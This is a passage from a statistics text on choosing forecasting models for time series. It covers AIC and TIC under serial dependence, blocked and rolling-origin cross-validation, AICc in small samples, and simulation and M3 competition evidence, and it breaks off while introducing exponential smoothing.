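In a time series, such as monthly inflation, each observation depends on earlier ones, and the data to predict continue the same series. Most of the results so far assumed independent observations, but they largely hold for a time series if it is stationary, meaning that its means, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and if the model accounts for the dependence. If the model misses some of the dependence, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation understate the prediction error.

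### The likelihood as a chain of forecasts

The log-likelihood of a series is a sum of one-step terms,

log f(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = Σ log f(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, θ),

and each term is the log score of a forecast of one observation from all the earlier ones. The expansion behind TIC works with these terms too, and only K changes. K entered the derivation as the variance of the summed first derivatives, divided by n. If the derivatives are correlated over time, that variance includes their covariances. With one parameter,

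K = variance of one derivative + 2 × (sum of the covariances at lags 1, 2, 3, …).

This is the long-run variance, which reduces to the ordinary variance when the model's one-step densities are correct. The argument behind the information identity then applies to each one-step density, so each derivative has mean zero given the past, and derivatives at different dates are uncorrelated. As a result, K equals J and the penalty is 2p. For the coefficients of an autoregression, the covariances are zero as long as the one-step errors are unpredictable, but K can still differ from J if the variance of the errors changes over time.

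Li and colleagues define K in this way, so their proof that TIC and AIC have the right average covers dependent data. To check their condition on the estimator, they require the dependence between distant observations to fade, though only at a logarithmic rate. They offer a simpler alternative for stationary series, but their argument for it assumes that the derivatives are uncorrelated, which a misspecified model doesn't guarantee. In their theorem, the new data are a second, independent series of n observations from the same process.

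Suppose each value of a series is half the previous value plus normal noise, scaled so that the series has variance 1. The model treats the values as independent draws with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. J is 1 and K is 1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 3, so the mean counts as three parameters and the correct penalty is 6. The expected squared error is about 1 + 3/n for an observation in a separate series, but only about 1 + 1/n for the next observation in the same series, because that observation tends to resemble the last few in the sample.

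The long-run variance is hard to estimate because the derivatives sum to zero at θ̂, which makes the sum of all their sample covariances exactly zero. The analyst therefore has to drop or down-weight the distant lags, and the penalty depends on how this is done. Adding the missing lag to the model is usually a better solution.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

The likelihood scores one-step forecasts, so AIC estimates one-step error, and a model that is best one step ahead may not be best at longer horizons. Suppose yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₂ plus noise. The latest value doesn't help predict the next one, so one-step AIC usually rejects a model whose only predictor is the latest value. But the same predictor reduces the error variance two steps ahead by a quarter.

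An analyst can instead regress the outcome h steps ahead directly on what is known today and compute a criterion for that regression. Its errors are correlated even when the model is right, because successive outcomes overlap. For example, suppose monthly growth is independent noise around a mean, and each month the analyst forecasts total growth over the next 12 months. Successive totals share 11 months, so the long-run variance of the errors is 12 times their ordinary variance. The mean therefore counts as 12 parameters, and AIC's usual penalty of 2 for one parameter would be far too small.

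### Leaving out single points

Leave-one-out has the same problem as AIC when a model misses some of the dependence. The neighbours of the omitted observation stay in the training data, and because they resemble it, they pull the estimate towards it. In the example with the misspecified mean, the average totals for 200 observations, in squared error, are:

| Estimate | Average |
|---|---|
| In-sample error | 197.0 |
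| In-sample error plus AIC's penalty of 2 | 199.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 199.0 |
| Five random folds | 199.2 |
| Leave-one-out with a gap of three on each side | 202.6 |
| Five consecutive blocks | 203.5 |
| In-sample error plus TIC's penalty with the long-run K | 203.0 |
| Actual error on a separate series | 203.0 |

Leave-one-out agrees with TIC only if TIC uses the ordinary variance of the derivatives, which is 1 here. The error also affects model choice. If the true mean is zero, leave-one-out selects the model that estimates the mean over the one that fixes it at zero in about 41% of large samples, compared with 16% under the correct penalty.

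There are two common remedies. Blocked cross-validation holds out consecutive stretches, so only the observations near the ends of a block have close neighbours in the training data. The other remedy is to leave a gap between the held-out observations and the training data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) recommends leave-one-out with a gap of l observations when errors are correlated because the model is misspecified. This method predicts each observation t from a model fitted to observations 1 to t − l − 1 and t + l + 1 to n. A longer gap removes more of the dependence but leaves less data for fitting. For direct forecasts h steps ahead, the gap must be at least h − 1 to keep overlapping outcomes out of the training data.

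*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) also lists hv-blocked cross-validation, which Racine proposed in 2000. It holds out a block and leaves a gap between the block and the training data on both sides. As with leave-d-out, holding out larger blocks raises the implied penalty per parameter.

All these corrections are small compared with the increase in prediction error from leaving out the lag. In the example, a model that includes the previous value would have an expected total of about 151.5, compared with 203 for the model with only a mean.

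### Ordinary k-fold for autoregressions

An autoregression turns a series into a regression table in which each row has yₜ as its outcome and the previous few values as its predictors. If we hold out row 50, y₅₀ is still in the training data as a predictor in row 51. Despite this apparent leakage, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary k-fold with random folds is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. Validity depends on whether the error in a held-out row is correlated with the prediction for that row, as with the covariance behind optimism. In the misspecified mean model, that correlation comes from the neighbouring errors.

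The condition holds when the fitted model contains a more suitable one as a special case, as an autoregression with too many lags does. Cross-validation can then measure how much the extra lags overfit. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) points out that this covers many machine-learning forecasters, such as neural networks whose inputs are lagged values. But an autoregression with too few lags can have correlated errors, and its cross-validated error may then be too low. The R routine that Caceres and Hyndman provide for autoregressions in *CVar* therefore includes a Ljung–Box test, which checks the residuals for serial correlation.

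In simulations and a real example, Bergmeir and colleagues found that k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with holding out the end of the series and with non-dependent cross-validation. The non-dependent method drops every training row that shares a value with a held-out row, which can remove most of the data. With five lags, each row shares values with ten others, so with five random folds only about 0.8¹¹, or 9%, of the rows remain for training (about 17 out of 200).

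Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that unpredictable errors are not enough to make cross-validation exactly unbiased. As in Wager's decomposition, the leave-one-out squared error contains a cross term between the noise and the error in the predicted mean, and earlier proofs assumed that this term averages zero. But if yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, deleting row i leaves εᵢ in the predictors of later rows, so the estimated coefficient still depends on it. The term does average zero if the data are independent, or if the errors are unrelated to past, present and future predictors, which rules out lagged outcomes as predictors.

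Lusompa's algebra is right, but the bias should be small in most stationary series. To first order, the error in the estimated coefficient is a sum of products of predictors and errors from the other rows. Multiplying one of these products by yᵢ₋₁εᵢ gives a term with two errors from different dates. The later error has mean zero given everything else in the term, so the term averages zero. The bias therefore comes only from the randomness of the denominator in the least squares formula. If the dependence fades quickly, the bias totals order 1/n over the sample, while each estimated coefficient adds about σ² to the summed squared error. The bias matters most in short, highly persistent series. Lusompa confirms that it disappears in large samples and suggests block methods for smaller ones.

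### Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation avoids the question of leakage by never using the future to predict the past. The steps are:

1. Choose a first origin m and a horizon h.
2. Fit the model to the observations up to m and forecast observation m + h.
3. Record the loss when the forecast meets the actual value.
4. Move the origin forward by one, refit the model and forecast again, until the target is observation n.
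5. Average the n − m − h + 1 losses.

The training data can be an expanding window, which always starts at the first observation, or a fixed-length window of the latest W observations. *lassopack* (2019) offers both for any forecast horizon. *Forecasting* (2020), in a section by Christoph Bergmeir, notes that many forecasting methods work through a series in order and have difficulty with gaps in the middle. This is another reason to evaluate them from a rolling origin.

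Rolling-origin evaluation uses data less efficiently than cross-validation. Bergmeir and Benítez make this criticism of the common practice of reserving the end of the series for testing in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*. Rolling the origin refits the model as data arrive, but the early observations are still never used for testing. With 100 observations and a first origin of 50, there are only 50 one-step losses. Estimating a coefficient raises their average by about 0.014σ² with an expanding window and 0.02σ² with a fixed window of 50, compared with 0.01σ² for a model fitted to all 100 observations.

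### From BIC to AIC by moving the first origin

When the first origin is at the start of the series, the accumulated one-step error behaves like BIC. If the model is close to correct, estimating a coefficient from t observations adds about σ²/t to the squared error of the next forecast. These increases add up to about σ² ln n, as with the plug-in forecasts discussed under BIC. Wei proved in 1992 that choosing the model with the smallest accumulated error is selection consistent.

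With a later first origin, the sum has fewer terms. If the first origin is at a share λ of the sample, the expected penalty for a needless parameter is only ln(1/λ) in units of σ², however long the series. For independent normal data with variance σ², compare again a model that estimates the mean with one that fixes it at zero. In large samples the rolling comparison chooses the larger model if

nȳₙ² − mȳₘ² > σ² ln(1/λ),

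where ȳₘ is the average of the first m observations and m = λn. When the true mean is zero, the two terms on the left are σ² times correlated chi-squared variables, and the probability of choosing the larger model depends only on λ:

| First origin, as a share of the sample | Needless mean accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 80% | 30% |

In *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, Kilian and Inoue (2003) proved that, for stationary series, selecting a model by simulated out-of-sample forecasts can pick an overparameterised one, with a probability that does not fall to zero as the sample grows. This result assumes that the evaluation period is a fixed share of the sample. Under suitable conditions, information criteria find the best approximating model among the candidates, even if all of them are wrong. For nested models, this requires a penalty that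 grows with the sample size, which BIC has but AIC does not.

Costantini and Kunst, in *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, describe such a fixed share as comparable to AIC. In the example it can be worse than AIC, because a rolling comparison also collects less evidence for useful parameters. If the true mean is s standard errors from zero, the left side of the inequality averages s²(1 − λ) in units of σ², so a first origin at the middle of the sample loses half the evidence. At s = 2, the rolling comparison accepts the mean in about 63% of samples and AIC in 72%. When the true mean is zero, the rolling comparison accepts it in 21% of samples and AIC in 16%. In a 2002 working paper for the European Central Bank, Inoue and Kilian made a related argument about significance tests, that in-sample tests tend to find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests because they have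 greater power.

Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013), in *Consistent Model Selection*, simulated the problem with fixed windows, using data modelled on quarterly American inflation from 1957 to 2004. The smaller model predicts the change in inflation from its last two changes. The larger one adds four lags of capacity utilisation, a measure of how fully factories are used. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method chose the correct model.

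| Method | n | Smaller model correct | Larger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 100 | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| BIC | 250 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Window of 20% | 100 | 99.6% | 23.3% |
| Window of 20% | 250 | 99.1% | 91.1% |
| Window of 50% | 100 | 74.6% | 81.0% |
| Window of 50% | 250 | 73.5% | 98.5% |
| Window of 80% | 100 | 33.9% | 84.8% |
| Window of 80% | 250 | 36.8% | 94.1% |

The rolling comparison did not get better at rejecting unnecessary lags as the sample grew. With a 50% window, it chose the smaller model in 74.3% of simulations even at n = 1,000. An unnecessary coefficient adds about σ²/W to each of the n − W squared forecast errors, where W is the window length. The total increase is therefore about 4σ² for a 20% window, σ² for 50% and 0.25σ² for 80%, regardless of n.

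Inoue and colleagues proved that the rolling comparison is consistent if the window grows at least as fast as √n but more slowly than n. A window of fixed length isn't enough. For example, in a series with constant mean c and independent noise of variance σ², forecasting with the last value gives an expected squared error of 2σ², while forecasting zero gives c² + σ². The comparison therefore selects the zero forecast whenever |c| is smaller than σ, however long the series. Inoue and colleagues also warn that a short window is only for choosing a model. If the parameters are constant, the final forecast should use all the data.

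Many researchers accept the more complex model only if it forecasts better over the evaluation period by a statistically significant margin, usually judged by the Diebold–Mariano test. Costantini and Kunst argue that the comparison already penalizes complexity, so the test adds a second penalty. In their simulations with nested models, one autoregressive and one with an additional moving-average term, the test made forecasts worse over most of the parameter space and helped mainly when the simple model was true. With two non-nested models, neither of them true, the test helped in 34 of 48 designs at n = 100 and in 25 at n = 200. The simpler autoregression usually forecast better in these designs, so a bias towards it was useful.

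### When the future differs from the past

Every method so far estimates the error on data from the same process as the sample. If the process changes, the large-sample equivalences do not ensure a good choice of model. Kilian and Inoue show that when the models ignore a structural change, both information criteria and simulated out-of-sample comparisons may select a model with a strictly higher error than the best approximating one. Rossi's *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2019) describes such instabilities as widespread in economic series.

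Inoue and colleagues give an example where the mean drifts steadily from −½ to ½ over the sample. The full-sample mean is zero, so a model with a constant fits no better than a forecast of zero. BIC therefore chooses the zero forecast, which is poor by the end of the sample. With 200 observations and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error for the next observation is about 1.26 for both the zero forecast and the full-sample average, but 1.04 for the average of the last 40 observations. A rolling comparison with short windows detects this difference because it re-estimates the constant as the mean moves.

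A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but uses more outdated data. In this example, the expected error is lowest with a window of about 43 observations, and the best length grows like n^(2/3). The proof that rolling comparisons remain consistent when parameters drift requires windows that grow more slowly than n^(2/3), so that bias from old data doesn't affect which model is chosen. The best window for selecting a model is therefore shorter than the best window for forecasting with it.

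With a sudden break, the trade-off depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the mean of a series of 100 observations shifted by δ before the last 20. The full-sample average has a squared bias of 0.64δ² and a variance of 0.01σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, while the average of the last 20 observations has no bias and a variance of 0.05σ². Discarding the first 80 observations is better if the shift exceeds σ/4. An analyst would also have to estimate the date of the break, which adds error.

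A similar argument supports evaluating models only on their recent forecasts, since losses from before a break reflect conditions that no longer exist. But short evaluation periods are noisy. Suppose two forecasts differ by Δ, one of them equals the true mean, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The difference in their squared errors averages Δ² per period, with a standard deviation of 2σΔ. Identifying the better forecast with 95% probability takes about 43 periods when Δ = σ/2 and 11 when Δ = σ. Evaluating only the last few forecasts is therefore worthwhile mainly after large breaks.

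No evaluation of past forecasts can allow for a break that hasn't happened yet. In the simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, a break after the end of the sample dominated the forecast error, and the choice of model made almost no difference. Carrying the last value forward improved accuracy if the break had already happened at the end of the sample, but reduced it if there was no break or the break came later. Simple arithmetic shows the same pattern. If the mean is stable, the last value has an expected squared error of 2σ² and the long-run mean has σ². If the mean shifts by δ in the final period of the sample, the last value still has 2σ², but the old mean has σ² + δ². If the shift comes one period later, both errors are δ² higher than with a stable mean, so the old mean is better again.

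## Small samples: AICc and simulation studies

The penalties in AIC and TIC come from expansions in which n grows while p stays fixed. A 25-year quarterly series has only 100 observations, and a model with a few predictors and several lags of each can easily have 20 parameters.

### Why AIC fails when p is close to n

For Gaussian regression, AIC is n ln(RSS/n) + 2p, where RSS is the residual sum of squares, so each extra coefficient adds 2 to the penalty. Adding a useless coefficient to a model that already has q coefficients removes about 1/(n − q) of the RSS on average, which lowers n ln(RSS/n) by about n/(n − q). This reduction is close to 1 in a small model but exceeds 2 once q is more than half of n, and from then on useless coefficients lower AIC on average.

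Suppose that 20 outcomes are independent normal draws with variance 1 and that no predictor affects them. The table gives average values without the constant n ln(2π) + n. The last column shows the error on new outcomes at the same predictor values.

| Parameters, including the variance | AIC | BIC | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 16.1 | 30.6 |
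| 15 | 2.4 | 17.3 | 122.4 |
| 17 | −3.6 | 13.3 | 302.4 |

On average, AIC ranks the model with 17 parameters ahead of the one that estimates only a mean and a variance. BIC has a heavier penalty, so it fails in the same way only with more parameters. With 19 parameters, BIC averages −0.7, below the 3.9 of the smallest model, although the larger model's average error is infinite.

### The exact correction for Gaussian regression

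For a linear model with normal errors, the optimism has an exact formula. Let σ̂² = RSS/n be the estimated variance. On n new outcomes ỹᵢ at the same predictor values, the loss of the fitted model is

n ln(2πσ̂²) + Σ(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / σ̂².

The in-sample loss has the same first term, and its second term is exactly n. The optimism is therefore the average of Σ(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/σ̂², minus n. If the model contains the true mean and the errors have constant variance σ², the calculation takes three steps:

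1. The sum Σ(ỹᵢ − ŷᵢ)² averages (n + q)σ², with nσ² from the new noise and qσ² from estimating q coefficients.
2. RSS/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − q degrees of freedom, and the average of its reciprocal is 1/(n − q − 2).
3. The coefficients are independent of RSS, so the average of the ratio is the product of these two averages, times n.

The optimism is n(n + q)/(n − q − 2) − n. Since p = q + 1, this simplifies to 2pn/(n − p − 1), and the corrected criterion is

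AICc = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + 2pn/(n − p − 1).

The correction adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to AIC, which vanishes as n grows with p fixed. With 20 observations, the penalties are:

| Parameters | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14.3 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 44.4 | 30.0 |

At n = 20, AICc penalises models more heavily than BIC from six parameters on. At n = 100 that happens only from 56.

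Sugiura derived this correction for linear regression in 1978. In 1989 Hurvich and Tsai derived it for autoregressions and proved that AICc, like AIC, is asymptotically efficient if the true model has infinitely many parameters. The formula is only approximate for autoregressions because their predictors are past outcomes.

The exact result requires a correctly specified model, and misspecification can raise or lower the true optimism. For a normal model with a mean and a variance, AICc's penalty at n = 25 is 4.55, close to the 4.54 that Kitagawa found by simulating normal data. With Laplace data, Kitagawa found 7.75, but AICc's penalty is still 4.55. AICc overestimates the optimism when a candidate omits important terms. For example, if a model with four coefficients is fitted to 20 observations, and the omitted terms contribute 20σ² to the squared distance between the true means and the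 model, the optimism is about 6.8 but AICc's penalty is 14.3. This overestimate does less harm because the model's poor fit already raises its AICc.

AICc also estimates the error at the old predictor values. With 20 observations, normally distributed predictors with mean zero, and no intercept, the optimism at new values is 16.2 for four coefficients, compared with AICc's 14.3, and 64.4 for nine coefficients, compared with 44.4.

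The correction changes which models win. In a regression with 20 observations, the probabilities that each criterion accepts one more useless coefficient are:

| Parameters before and after | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 21% | 9% | 13% |
| 9 and 10 | 31% | 4% | 21% |

AIC's rate in large samples is 16%. In small samples it rises as the model grows, and so does BIC's, while AICc's falls.

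Hurvich and Tsai tested AICc on choosing the order of an autoregression, meaning the number of past values it uses. According to Piłatowska (2013), they simulated series of 30 observations from an autoregression with large coefficients and compared AICc with AIC, BIC and the Hannan–Quinn criterion. When the true order was finite, AICc chose it better than any other asymptotically efficient method. This result does not cover BIC and Hannan–Quinn, which are not asymptotically efficient. Large coefficients make the real lags easy to detect, so the main danger in the simulation was overfitting, and a heavy penalty carried little risk of underfitting.

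The correction matters more in vector autoregressions, which predict each of several series from the past of all of them and so have many coefficients. A model with five series and four lags has 100 lag coefficients. Hurvich and Tsai (1993), in *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive Model Selection*, extended AICc to these models and again found that it chose the order better than AIC in small samples.

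### Weak predictors

AICc corrects the average of the estimated error. It does little about the noise that makes weak predictors hard to tell from useless ones. Hirano and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, isolate this problem by letting every coefficient shrink like 1/√n, so that its size in standard errors stays the same and no method can identify the best model with certainty. They compare three ways to choose predictors:

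- AIC on the full sample.
- Rolling-origin forecasts of the second half, followed by estimation on the full sample.
- AIC on the first half, followed by estimation on the second half only (the split-sample method).

In large samples, the full-sample estimates contain all the information in the data about the coefficients, and AIC depends on the data only through them. The other two methods also depend on how the evidence happens to be divided between earlier and later observations, which is noise. Hirano and Wright remove this noise by simulating many possible divisions, holding the full-sample estimates fixed, and averaging the results. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, this averaging cannot increase the expected loss if the loss is convex, as squared error is. Bagging has a similar effect. It draws new samples from the data with replacement, repeats the selection and estimation on each, and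 averages the estimates.

Formulas in their appendix allow an exact calculation for one predictor whose true coefficient is s standard errors from zero. The table gives the added squared error over n new observations, in units of the noise variance. Always keeping the predictor adds 1.

| s | AIC | AIC with bagging | Split-sample | Split-sample with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
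| 1 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 3.68 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 3.10 | 1.92 |

Bagging smooths AIC's jump between dropping a predictor and keeping it. This helps at intermediate values of s and hurts slightly at the extremes. Averaging always improves the split-sample method, but with a single predictor of moderate strength, the method still does much worse than AIC because it estimates the coefficient from half the data.

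The ranking changes when most of the candidates are useless. Each useless predictor adds 0.57 to the error under AIC and 0.09 under the averaged split-sample method. With four useless predictors and one real one at s = 3, the totals are 3.6 and 2.9. Hirano and Wright find that with five or more candidates, of which only one matters, the averaged split-sample method has a lower error than AIC, bagged or not, whatever the size of the real coefficient.

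They checked these calculations by simulating 100 observations with independent standard normal predictors and errors, and scored each method by the squared error of its next forecast. With one or three candidate predictors, AIC generally forecast best, followed by the rolling comparison and then the split-sample method, unless they added averaging or bagging. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave results very close to AIC's, so the equivalence between the two held at this sample size.

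### Adding a significance test

Some forecasters add a significance test to a rolling comparison, which penalises complexity a second time. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, test this practice on simulated series. Their basic method forecasts the second half of each series with both models and picks the one with the lower squared error. The versions with a significance test keep the simpler model unless the test favours the complex one at the 5% level. They compare these methods with AIC, using the squared error of the forecast for the final observation.

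In the first design, the candidates are a first-order autoregression, AR(1), and an ARMA(1,1) model, which adds a moving-average term for the previous error. The data always come from an ARMA(1,1), but over much of the parameter space the AR(1) still forecasts better at n = 50 and n = 100 because it has one fewer coefficient to estimate. When the true moving-average coefficient was zero, AIC and the unguarded comparison accepted the extra term about as often as a test at the 20% level would. A Diebold–Mariano test with bootstrapped critical values reduced this rate to about 5%.

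The bootstrapped test improved forecasts at n = 50 when the moving-average term was small, but much less often at n = 100. Over the whole parameter space, AIC gave about equally good forecasts with far less computing. A test that relied on the normal distribution did badly, as did the Giacomini–White test, which checks whether the complex model forecasts better after allowing for errors in its estimated parameters. Both tests kept the AR(1) model even when the moving-average term was large.

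In the other three designs, usually none of the candidate models was correct. One used 48 ARMA(2,2) processes, with an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1) as candidates. Another used a threshold model of American output growth, with coefficients that depend on whether growth has been positive and whether it is rising. The last used inflation from a three-variable model of the British economy. The table gives mean squared errors at n = 100, and its first column shows averages over the 48 processes.

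| Method | ARMA(2,2) | Output growth (× 10⁻⁴) | British inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the autoregression | 1.189 | 1.115 | 0.174 |
| Always the ARMA model | 1.502 | 1.133 | 0.197 |
| Rolling comparison | 1.191 | 1.113 | 0.183 |
| Rolling comparison with a normal Diebold–Mariano test | 1.185 | 1.112 | 0.181 |
| AIC | 1.185 | 1.131 | 0.177 |

Most of these differences are tiny. For output growth, the rolling comparison gave identical forecasts with and without the test in about three-quarters of the 1,000 series. Of the rest, the test improved 123 forecasts and worsened 122. AIC did slightly worse than either version for output growth and better than both for inflation.

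The bootstrapped test, which worked well in the first design, was the worst of the selection methods in the ARMA(2,2) design, with an average of 1.374. It did badly even for the 12 processes in which the AR(2) was correct, probably because the ARMA(1,1) forecasts those series so poorly that the test statistic is usually strongly negative. The bootstrapped critical value is then negative too, and the test accepts the ARMA model in some samples where it has the worse forecasting record.

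Strict tests can also increase prediction error when the simpler model is clearly worse. For a first-order moving average with a large coefficient, the AR(2) had an error of 1.086 and the ARMA(1,1) had 1.006. Selecting by AIC gave 1.012, and the rolling comparison gave 1.020, or 1.083 with the Giacomini–White test added.

The working paper concludes that the test made forecasts of British inflation worse, but its results show small improvements over the comparison without the test at both n = 100 and n = 200. In the published version of 2020, Costantini and Kunst report some gains from testing in small samples, but find that the evidence against it dominates. That verdict is reasonable for the nested design. In the other designs, whether one tests matters less than whether the autoregression suits the data.

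### How strict to be

*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* treats the significance level as a choice. Suppose a regression has two predictors, and the coefficient of the second is s standard errors from zero. Dropping the second predictor improves the average forecast if s² is below n/(n + 2), so the break-even point is almost exactly s = 1. As in the derivation of AIC, this gives a threshold of 2 for the squared t-value, which corresponds to a test at the 16% level.

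The paper also examines a shift in the second predictor, which jumps by four of its standard deviations just as the forecast period begins. With 50 observations and a known new value, the expected squared forecast error, relative to always keeping the predictor, is:

| s | No shift, 5% test | No shift, 16% test | Shift, 5% test | Shift, 16% test | Shift, always drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.724 | 0.756 | 0.709 |
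| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 1.016 | 1.449 | 1.256 | 1.927 |
| 3 | 1.023 | 1.008 | 1.366 | 1.136 | 3.450 |
| 4 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 1.095 | 1.022 | 5.582 |

The shift makes the choice matter more but barely changes how large the true coefficient must be for keeping the predictor to improve predictions. Leaving the predictor out adds an error of its value times the true coefficient, while keeping it adds an error of its value times the error in the estimated coefficient. An unusual value therefore increases both losses by about the same factor.

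These ratios weight the two models' errors by how often the test picks each one. That ignores Findley's point that a useless predictor is selected in the samples where estimating its coefficient does the most harm. With that correction, the 16% test reduces the error by about 0.8% instead of 1.6% at s = 0 without a shift, and raises it by about 1.2% instead of 1.6% at s = 2.

Simulations with more predictors show that loose selection can help or hurt forecasts, depending on which predictors shift. In one set, the forecaster knew the future values of the predictors. When the relevant predictors shifted, the mean squared error was 54.4 for an autoregression that ignored all predictors, 16.4 for a selected model and 11.4 for the model with every predictor. When only irrelevant predictors shifted, the order reversed, with errors of 1.15, 3.19 and 6.71. An irrelevant predictor with a small estimated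 coefficient adds little error until its value jumps. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* therefore supports a looser significance level than the usual 5%, with a warning about irrelevant variables that may shift.

### Finding the right variables

Many simulation studies score selection methods on whether they recover the true model, which can rank the methods differently than prediction error does. Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, simulated regressions in which three of six candidate predictors had a coefficient of 1 and the others had 0. The noise variance was 6.25, 16 or 100, the sample size ranged from 50 to 6,400, and the correlation between predictors ranged from 0 to 0.9. They simulated 100 datasets for each combination and searched all 64 possible models.

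BIC's share of exactly correct choices approached 100% as n grew, while AIC's peaked at about 69%. In theory, AIC leaves out all of three uncorrelated useless predictors in about 60% of large samples. The 69% peak fits this, since the highest of many noisy percentages will exceed the true one. The lasso, tuned by ten-fold cross-validation, was correct in at most 23% of datasets. About 30% of the predictors it selected were useless even in large samples, though it missed fewer real ones than the other methods when n was small.

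A stepwise search, which adds or removes one predictor at a time, reached at most about 90% with either AIC or BIC. With only six predictors, a stepwise search by AIC should nearly always reach the same model as the full search, so the search probably used a stricter stopping rule than AIC.

With 50 candidate predictors, 25 of which have real effects, there are about 10¹⁵ possible models. Xu and colleagues searched them with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters good models to find better ones. AIC almost never chose the correct model, as expected in theory, because at its rejection rate for a single useless predictor, the chance of rejecting all 25 is about 1%. BIC chose the correct model nearly 100% of the time at n = 3,200 when the effects were large and at n = 6,400 when they were medium.

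The results favour BIC for identifying variables, but the study did not measure prediction error. That error can be calculated for the six-predictor design if the predictors are independent and the noise variance is 100. At n = 1,600, each real coefficient is four standard errors from zero. BIC then chooses exactly the right model in about 72% of samples and AIC in 59%, but BIC predicts worse because missing one real predictor adds far more error than including a useless one. Over 1,600 new observations, model selection by BIC adds about 7.0 times the noise variance to the total squared error, compared with 4.8 times for AIC. At n = 6,400, BIC almost never misses a real predictor, and the corresponding figures are 3.1 for BIC and 4.7 for AIC.

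A study of animal movement provides a test over a wide range of sample sizes. Barra and Ladiana (2026), in *Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism*, ask whether the length of each straight run in an animal's path depends on the lengths of earlier runs. Their models use the previous K runs, and K = 0 means no memory. When the true K is 0, AIC compares the no-memory model with several larger ones, so it has more than one chance to go wrong. They give the large-sample probability of a false detection as

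1 − exp[−Σ (1/k) P(χ²ₖ > 2k)],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to the largest K considered and χ²ₖ has k degrees of freedom. This gives 24.8% for up to four runs and 28.8% with no limit. The formula is exact only without a limit. For a maximum of one it gives 14.6%, where AIC's true rate is 15.7%, and for a maximum of four the exact figure is 25.5%.

In 300 simulated paths at each length from 250 to 16,000 runs, AIC's false-detection rate stayed near this level, while BIC's fell towards zero. Cross-validation with five consecutive blocks separated by gaps gave false detections in 28–35% of paths. It did no better than AIC, as the theory predicts when the held-out share is fixed.

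They then simulated 200 paths of 3,000 runs with real memory. BIC selected the correct K in 78% of them and never selected one that was too large, so it erred only by missing weak effects. AIC selected too large a K in 24%.

### Which selector did best

The table brings the comparisons together. "Best" refers to prediction error except where it says otherwise.

| Strength of effects | n | True model among the candidates? | Best selector | Study |
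|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in an autoregression | 30 | Yes | AICc, among efficient criteria, for finding the order | Hurvich and Tsai |
| One weak or moderate predictor, few candidates | 100 | Yes | AIC, if no method uses averaging or bagging | Hirano and Wright |
| One real predictor among five or more | Large-sample calculation | Yes | Split-sample with averaging | Hirano and Wright |
| Moving-average term zero or small | 50 | Yes | Rolling comparison with a bootstrapped test | Costantini and Kunst |
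| Large moving-average term | 100 | Yes | AIC | Costantini and Kunst |
| Various, ARMA(2,2) data | 100 | In some designs | AIC and the normal Diebold–Mariano test, level | Costantini and Kunst |
| Nonlinear output growth | 100 | No | Rolling comparison, with or without a test | Costantini and Kunst |
| Two or more standard errors, with a known shift in the predictor | 50 | Yes | 16% test, equivalent to AIC | *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* |
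| Large or medium, three of six predictors real | 800 or more | Yes | BIC, for finding the variables | Xu and colleagues |
| No dependence between runs | 250–16,000 | Yes | BIC, for avoiding false detections | Barra and Ladiana |

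## Comparisons on real forecasting data

Researchers know the process that generated a simulated series, but not the one behind real data such as sales or industrial production. They therefore hold out the last observations of each real series, use each selection method to choose a model based on the earlier data, and compare the models' forecasts with the held-out values.

Much of this work uses data from M3, a forecasting competition whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000. It has 3,003 series: 645 annual, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 of other kinds. The organisers withheld the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly one and 18 of each monthly one. The series are short. The longest annual series has 41 observations and the longest quarterly one has 64, according to *Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria* by Barrow, Kourentzes and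 Petropoulos.

The candidates usually come from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that correct a running estimate after each new observation. In the damped trend method, the level ℓ and the trend b change with the latest one-step error e:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

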